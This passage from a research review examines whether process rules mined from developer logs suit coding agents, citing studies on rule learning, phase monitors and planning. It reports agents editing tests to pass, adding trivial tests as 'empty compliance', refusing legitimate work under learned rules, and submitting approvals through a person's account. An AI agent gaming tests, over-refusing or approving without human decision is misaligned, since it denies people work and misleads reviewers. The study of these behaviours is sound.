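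Current language models would probably find many more, but bug reports mostly concern what the software should do ("ant should regenerate new copies") and seldom how developers should behave. Avery and colleagues also note that their results contain no information about whether anyone enforces a norm.

The comments that follow a breach would be a better source. The analyst would find all the merges that broke a candidate rule and compare the share that drew an objection with the share of compliant merges that did. If colleagues objected to 30 of 40 breaches and to 2 of 100 compliant merges, the rule is very likely a norm.

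This comparison doesn't work when nobody breaks the rule. Alcaraz points out that a learner who only observes may struggle to identify a prohibition if everyone complies with it. No one on the invented team has ever changed the database without a backup, so no one has ever complained about it. The comparison is also unreliable when there are few breaches. If Chloe objected to both of the unapproved merges in Ben's repository, the lower bound on how often a breach draws an objection would be only 22%.

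A lack of recorded objections is just as hard to interpret. If the logs show no objection to any of the 900 self-approvals, the team may think the practice is fine, junior developers may be afraid to criticise their seniors, or someone may have complained in person. And an objection can reflect just one person's taste. To check the method, researchers could show team members a breach, ask each of them privately whether it was a fault, and see whether past objections predicted the answers.

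### Learning from reviewed failures

AgentGuard (Dai and Wang, 2026) derives its rules from runs in which people have already identified something a coding agent did wrong, not from common behaviour. It turns each failure into a rule with five parts. One such rule applies when a task requires a fix to the source code and a test exposes the bug. Under this rule, the agent must not change the test to make it pass, unless the task asks for a correction to the test. It should instead fix the code and run the test again. The rule's fifth part gives the stage of work at which it applies.

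This approach can handle rare events because one failure is enough to create a rule. If an agent once changed a database without a backup and lost data, a reviewer's note on that run would create a rule requiring backups, except for databases that contain only test data. The standard also comes from a person's judgement rather than from how common a practice is.

Dai and Wang condensed 461 reviewed failures into 15 rules, then tested them on 100 other tasks. Each task included one step designed to cause trouble, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted every task three times with the rules and three times without them.

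| Result in 300 runs | Without the rules | With the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs with abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Runs that handled the troublesome step correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| Runs that finished all the legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Runs that refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Fully successful runs | 21.7% | 35.0% |

Abnormal behaviour fell sharply, and the rules raised the average cost of a run by only 2.5%. But the agent refused or abandoned legitimate work in about one run in five, which could be a greater nuisance in everyday use, where most tasks contain no trap. The three reviewers could also see which runs had used the rules, which may have influenced their verdicts. All the test runs used one model and one repository.

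The rules also give general advice that would suit almost any project, such as to diagnose a failed command before retrying it. An experienced engineer might have written much the same list in an afternoon. Dai and Wang did not compare their rules with such a list, so it is unclear how much the 461 failures contributed to them. The obvious next experiment is to give some agents the learned rules and others 15 rules written by an engineer who hadn't seen the failures. Both groups should also do ordinary tasks, so that the experiment penalizes unnecessary refusals.

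Learning from failures can also miss bad practices, because it depends on someone noticing the failures. If reviewers on the self-approving team see nothing wrong with self-approval, they will never label it a failure.

### Asking the maintainers

As a last remedy, the sceptics propose that a mined rule remain a suggestion until the maintainers accept it, much as RepoNorm grades an undocumented convention as merely "observed". Chloe could reject the self-approval rule in seconds and approve the backup rule, provided the analyst doesn't filter out rules about rare events before she sees them.

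Yet the people asked to judge a habit may be the ones who have it. If Chloe has approved her own changes for years, she may see the mined rule as a fair description of an efficient team. Someone outside the team, such as a security engineer, would be more likely to question it, but may not know why a strange-looking practice makes sense in this project.

A recorded approval also doesn't guarantee that a maintainer thought about the rule, or even saw it. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this problem at Bashi AI, a London start-up where Manji leads the technical work. From 3 to 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main branch, excluding those by a dependency bot, had an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that a coding agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions and left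 others to the agents, but kept no record of which.

The rule precedence(approve, merge) has a confidence of 1 in that log, although for more than a quarter of the merges nobody can show that a person decided anything. If the same agents handled a list of mined rules, they could mark 50 rules "approved by the technical lead" that no person had read. Manji recommends keeping separate records of who had the authority to decide and which account carried out the action. For mined rules, the record should also include the maintainer's reason and at least one breach that the maintainer considers a fault, partly so that approval takes more effort than a click.

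### A comparison of the remedies

No study has tested these remedies on the same set of rules. Researchers could do so by mining the logs of about 20 projects and selecting 30 rules for each, including common rules, rare rules and a few false ones made by reversing the order of events. They would then describe a concrete breach of each rule, such as "Ben changed the structure of the customer database without making a backup."

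Five members of each team would independently say whether the breach was a fault, without seeing how often colleagues had followed the rule. Two engineers from outside the project would judge whether it was likely to cause harm. If the team tolerates a breach that both outsiders consider dangerous, the habit mined from the logs is probably a bad one. If the team objects but the outsiders see no danger, the rule may be a harmless local norm, which an agent should usually still follow.

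Before seeing any of these answers, the researchers would use each remedy to choose rules. They would compare these rules with those chosen by a plain confidence cut-off and by a language model that had read only the project's written guide. If the cut-off did as well as the remedies, common practice would be a better guide to acceptable practice than the sceptics believe. If the language model did as well, mining would have added little.

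The paper should report the results for rare rules separately. Most rules in a log concern everyday events, so a method could match the developers on 95% of the rules and still miss every rare one, such as the rule about backups.

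## Do ordering rules made by people suit agents?

Suppose Chloe and her colleagues have confirmed that a mined rule is a sensible norm. They adopted it for people, who write code slowly and usually do one task at a time. An agent writes code in minutes, and a team may run ten agents at once, with another agent reviewing their work. Whether the rule should apply to agents depends on its purpose.

### What the rules are for

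The rule "pass the tests before merging" protects the product, and that reason holds for agents too, because a crash at the checkout costs the shop money whoever caused it. But the usual version of the rule is too weak for parallel work. Suppose one agent renames a function while another adds a call to the old name. Each change passes CI on its own, and both merges satisfy precedence(pass CI, merge), but the combined code crashes. To catch this, the team would have to test each change together with everything merged before it. People cause this problem too, but ten agents will cause it more often.

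Agents may also need a step that people don't. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that, by default, a person must approve each CI run on changes by Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, before it starts. CI jobs may have access to secrets such as passwords, so running code that nobody has read is a risk. Administrators can now turn this step off to get test results sooner. A team might not find such a rule in its developers' old logs.

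The rule "discuss a feature before coding it" mainly saves developers' time. Suppose Ben has a one-in-five chance of spending 16 hours on a feature nobody wants, and a half-hour discussion would prevent it. The discussion saves an expected 3.2 hours. If an agent writes the feature and Ben needs 20 minutes to see that it is wrong, the discussion saves an expected four minutes and takes thirty. Ben should ask the agent for a draft instead, unless the discussion has another use, such as letting Ana explain what customers have complained about.

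When agents write code quickly, reading it becomes the slow part. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built a product without writing any code by hand, in an estimated tenth of the usual time. According to a ZenML summary, human review became the team's main bottleneck at three to five pull requests per engineer per day. Norms that save reviewers' time, such as running the tests before requesting a review, therefore matter more with agents than without them.

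The norm that a second person approves a change has two purposes. The reviewer may spot a mistake, and someone other than the author becomes answerable for the change. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* keeps this norm for agents. It warns users who give Copilot a task that their own approval of the resulting pull request won't count toward the required number of approvals, which in effect treats them as authors.

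Yet the second reviewer no longer has to be a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a new option, off by default, that lets Copilot's approval count toward the requirement. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot could automatically review bots' pull requests, including those from its own coding agent. If a repository used both, precedence(approve, merge) could hold for a change that no person had seen.

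An agent can do part of the reviewer's job. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments, for instance, rejected nearly every cheat. But a reviewer that runs the same model as the author may miss the same problems, and it can't be held responsible for the change. A team that cares about responsibility should write "a person who did not request the change" into the rule. Such precision would also help with PM4AA's specifications, which left readers unsure when an agent may act alone.

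By contrast, Lopopolo's team let few checks block a merge and had agents do almost all of the review, according to bra1ndump's notes on the post. That may be reasonable for an internal test product, where a team can correct most mistakes quickly. But in payment code, a bad merge can do lasting harm even if an agent writes the correction in two minutes. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary that shares the post's title, is more moderate and recommends directing people's input to where it matters most.

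### How Graphectory finds skipped and reordered phases

Researchers who want to study whether order affects results first have to reduce a trajectory of perhaps a hundred commands to a few meaningful steps. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a graph called Graphectory. Each distinct action is a node, and arrows show which action followed which. If the agent repeats an action, an arrow leads back to the existing node, which makes loops easy to find.

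A program then assigns each action to localisation (finding the bug), patching (changing the code) or validation (checking the change). Running a test or editing a test file counts as localisation before the first patch and as validation after it. Editing the application's own code always counts as patching. Actions that fit none of these phases, such as submitting the finished work, get the label "general".

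Finally, the program writes the phases as a string of letters and combines repeats. Suppose an agent investigates the discount-code crash by reading three files and running a script that triggers it, then edits one file and runs the script again. Its string is L₄PV. The expected order is LPV, but the agent may return to earlier phases, so LPLPV also complies. LPL violates the rule because it has no validation, and PLV violates it because patching comes before localisation.

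Liu and colleagues analysed 4,000 runs of two agent frameworks, each with four models, on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues from Python projects. Successful runs almost always ended in validation, while failed ones often ended in localisation or patching. Difficulty could explain much of this, since a hard issue makes an agent go back and forth and also makes it more likely to fail. Agents can also succeed without the full sequence. On one Django issue, SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V3 fixed the bug with the sequence L₆P, which includes no validation.

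The researchers also tested a monitor that followed SWE-agent's runs live. When the agent skipped a phase or repeated a cycle of actions, the monitor cancelled the latest step and reported the problem to the agent. If the agent stayed in one phase too long, the monitor only sent advice. The test covered 86 cases in which these problems had recurred.

| Model | Cases | Solved: no monitor | Solved: monitor | Plan violations: no monitor | Plan violations: monitor |
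| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 11.8% | 35.3% | 52.9% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 8.7% | 21.7% | 73.9% | 17.4% |
| Devstral-small | 46 | 10.9% | 17.8% | 37.0% | 8.9% |

The gains were about ten more solved issues in total. All 86 cases involved repeated cycles, which the monitor nearly eliminated, so breaking the cycles may explain most of the gains. The comparison also favoured the monitor, because without it an issue counted as solved only if all the recurring problem runs solved it. Still, cancelling a single step seems better than ending the run, which reduced correct answers for all seven models in the AgentLTL experiments.

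### Changing the plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, tested the effect of a plan more directly by rewriting the one in SWE-agent's instructions. The standard plan has four phases: navigate to the relevant code (N), reproduce the bug with a new test (R), patch the code (P) and validate the patch with new tests (V). They measure how well a run complies with a plan in three ways:

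- Phase compliance (PPC) is the share of planned phases that occur.
- Order compliance (POC) is the largest number of phases whose first occurrences are in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- Phase fidelity (PPF) is the number of planned phases divided by the number of planned phases plus any unplanned ones that occur.

The overall score is their geometric mean, PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3).

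Suppose an agent triggers the discount-code crash with a new test before it opens any files. It then navigates, patches, validates and runs the shop's existing tests. All four planned phases occur, so PPC is 1. Three of them (R, P and V) are in the planned order, so POC is 3/4. Running existing tests counts as a fifth, unplanned phase, so PPF is 4/5. The overall score is (1 × 0.75 × 0.8)^(1/3), or about 0.84. A low score is poor evidence of bad work, because the agent loses points for reproducing the bug early, which seems harmless, and for running the existing tests, which most teams would insist on.

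The study covers 21,120 runs with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Under the standard plan, successful runs complied significantly better than failed ones for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but the difference was not significant for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy issues and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, so its failed runs complied better than its successful ones, though not significantly. Someone who saw only GPT-5 mini's runs might have concluded that following the plan does harm.

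Changing the instructions gives better evidence about causes.

| Change to the standard plan | Effect on the number of issues solved |
| --- | --- |
| no plan | fell for all four models, but only slightly for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini |
| no reproduction | fell for all four |
| no validation | fell sharply for GPT-5 mini, slightly for DeepSeek-V3 |
| existing tests added at the start and end | fell slightly for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, more for DeepSeek-V3 |
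| summary added at the end | little change, except a large fall for DeepSeek-R1 |
| patch before reproduction | fell moderately for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, rose from 191 to 196 for DeepSeek-V3 |
| standard plan repeated every five steps | rose for all four |

DeepSeek-R1 often stopped formatting its tool calls correctly when the plan changed, so its results are hard to interpret. Having a plan and keeping its phases both helped the other models. There is less evidence on order because only one setting changed the order alone. DeepSeek-V3's small gain in that setting disappeared when Liu and colleagues kept only the issues with consistent results across three runs of the standard plan. Devstral-small often did not follow the new order and still reproduced the bug first.

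The reminders raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3, yet all four models solved more issues, which is hard to explain if success depends on compliance. The researchers suggest that reminders stop an agent from drifting into unrelated parts of the project, which would help regardless of the order the plan prescribed.

The standard plan also got in the way sometimes. Each model solved 11 to 34 issues without a plan that it failed to solve with the standard one. Much of that was chance, but 4 to 16 such issues per model remained after the researchers accounted for variation between runs. In these cases, the agent followed the plan and wrote a reproduction test, but the test was wrong, and the agent kept revising its patch without success. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. That patch may have come partly from memory, since the benchmark's published fixes can appear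 in training data.

All four models date from 2025 or earlier and are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. A stronger model may follow a plan more closely and need it less, so these results are weak evidence of how a plan would affect it.

### Instructions to test

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports two other experiments, on the norm that developers should write tests. It used somewhat newer models, though still not the strongest of late 2026. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for only 2.4% of the 500 issues. When told to write at least one, it did so for about 96%, and its output grew by a fifth. It solved 359 issues either way, because it solved 27 new ones but failed on 27 it had solved before. Kimi K2 Thinking, told not to write new tests, read about half as much text and solved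 13 fewer issues. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a loss of up to six percentage points. The agents could still run the projects' existing tests, so the results don't show that testing is useless.

*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) comes closer to testing order. A small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, was told to write tests before code on 100 issues. The share of previously passing tests that its patches broke rose from 6.1% to 9.9%. When the model also received a map showing which tests a change might affect, the share fell to 1.8%. However, three issues account for about three-quarters of the tests broken under the plain test-first instruction. The share of patches that broke at least one test barely differed, at 30% without instructions and 33% in both other settings. The experiment is a reason to tell an agent which tests a change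 might affect, but it is weak evidence that writing tests first does harm.

### Empty compliance

Tests that mock every component are an example of what might be called empty compliance, in which an agent satisfies an ordering rule without achieving its purpose. For a simpler example, suppose Ben's team requires a new test to pass before anyone merges a bug fix. An agent edits the checkout code, adds a test that checks whether 1 equals 1, and merges after the test passes. The trace ⟨edit file, add test, pass test, merge⟩ satisfies precedence(pass test, merge), but the checkout page may still crash. Graphectory would label the test run as validation, because its labels depend on the kind of action and when it happened.

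An agent can write weak tests without trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues found that the test files Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for issues it solved averaged about 20 statements that print a value and 5 that check one. Printing helps an agent see what the program does, but a wrong printed value doesn't make a test fail. *REAgent* (2026) counted a test as correct only if it reproduced the original bug and passed once the correct fix was in place. When a model wrote tests without extra guidance, only about 13% were correct.

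A team can add conditions on content to the rule. If c₀ is the code before the fix and c is the merged commit, a better version would allow merge(c) only if fail(t, c₀) and pass(t, c) have occurred for some new test t. The test that 1 equals 1 would not qualify because it also passes on the old code.

| Added condition | What it catches | What a checker needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the tested commit is the merged commit | code pushed after the tests ran | commit identifiers in the log |
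| the new test fails on the old code and passes on the new | a test that always passes | results for both versions |
| it fails on the old code with the reported error | a test that failed because of a typing mistake | the error message and the issue |
| it fails when a program inserts small errors into the fix | a test that runs the code but hardly checks the result | extra test runs |
| it expects the right behaviour | a test that confirms a mistake | someone who knows what the shop should do |

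An ordinary CI log can be used to check only the first condition, because CI normally tests just the new code. The team could configure CI to check the next three and record the results, though these checks apply mainly to bug fixes. The last condition isn't in any event log. For example, the agent could stop the crash by applying the discount twice and write a test that expects the doubled discount. That test could meet the other four conditions even though the shop would be undercharging customers.

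### Familiar order and better methods

Defenders of human ordering rules argue that a familiar order makes an agent's work easier to review. If the agent reproduces the bug, fixes it and then tests the fix, a reviewer knows where to look for each step.

*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) provides a little support for applying people's ordering rules to agents. Five people searched agents' trajectories for items such as a command repeated at least 20 times. They gave 2 correct answers in 25 attempts with a text viewer, and 21 with a graph that coloured each action by phase. But everyone used the text viewer first, the tasks suited visual search, and nobody had to judge whether a change was safe to merge. The graph also coloured finished runs, whatever order the agents had worked in. The study therefore supports labelling an agent's steps, but not necessarily prescribing their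 order.

An agent could also work in any order and then present the failing test, the fix and the passing test in the order Chloe expects. That would help her, but anyone who later mined the pull requests would mistake the order of presentation for the order of work.

Critics of these rules object that a rigid order can block better methods. Ben's team might ask ten agents for different fixes and then use one set of tests to choose among them. "Reproduce the bug before editing" would make all ten wait for a test or write their own. The issues that models solved only without a plan are some evidence for this objection, and so are the results in *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026). The paper scored the process behind 1,136 successful runs by eight models, some as recent as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. It classed 122 runs (10.7%) as "lucky passes", which had faults such as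 missing verification or phases in a confused order. But 15 of those 122 had taken a valid alternative approach, so a team that rejected every low-scoring run would have rejected some good methods.

The same study gives little reason to expect newer models to adopt an orderly process on their own. Lucky passes rose from 0.5% of successes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 18.7% for Opus 4.6.

The two sides disagree mostly about steps inside a run, which an agent can usually repeat or undo easily. A fixed order is easiest to justify for a merge, a release or a change to the customer database, because these affect other people. Inside the run, a departure from the usual order can be a reason to look more closely even when it isn't a fault. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues likewise recommend treating compliance as a signal rather than something to maximise.

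### Mined rules, written rules or none

The experiments above used generic plans, not rules mined from a project's developers, and most judged a patch by whether it passed a benchmark's tests. Passing tests is a limited measure of quality. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass SWE-bench, according to Alonso and colleagues.

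A better experiment would take place in working repositories. Researchers would randomly assign incoming issues to three groups and give them all to the same agent, with the same model and tools. The agent would receive ordering rules mined from the project's log for the first group, and ordering rules from the project's written guide for the second. For the third, it would receive no ordering rules but a text of similar length about the project, in case extra context alone affects the results. Branch protection would stay the same throughout, and the researchers would separately randomise risky changes, such as those to payment code.

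They would count reverts within 90 days, defects that developers trace to each change within six months, and the minutes people spend on review. Reviewers and the developers who trace defects should not know which rules the agent had. Review time matters because a rule might prevent a few defects only by doubling Chloe's workload.

The trial would have to be large. If developers revert 5% of changes without ordering rules and 3% with them, the trial would need about 1,500 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. RepoNorm's norms produced no statistically significant functional gains on 121 tasks, so a small trial could easily be inconclusive. Ten engineers who each handle four agent pull requests a day would produce the 4,500 changes needed for three groups in a little over five months.

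Agents in one group might copy habits from the others' merged work, which would make the groups more alike. Assigning whole repositories to each group would prevent this but require many more projects. The researchers should also inspect a random sample of tests and reviews from each group. If the agent consistently followed the mined rules but the number of defects stayed the same, the sample would help show whether the agent had complied only superficially or the rules were unnecessary. With enough changes, they could add a fourth group that received only the mined rules that maintainers had approved, to find out whether Chloe's judgement improves on the miner's.
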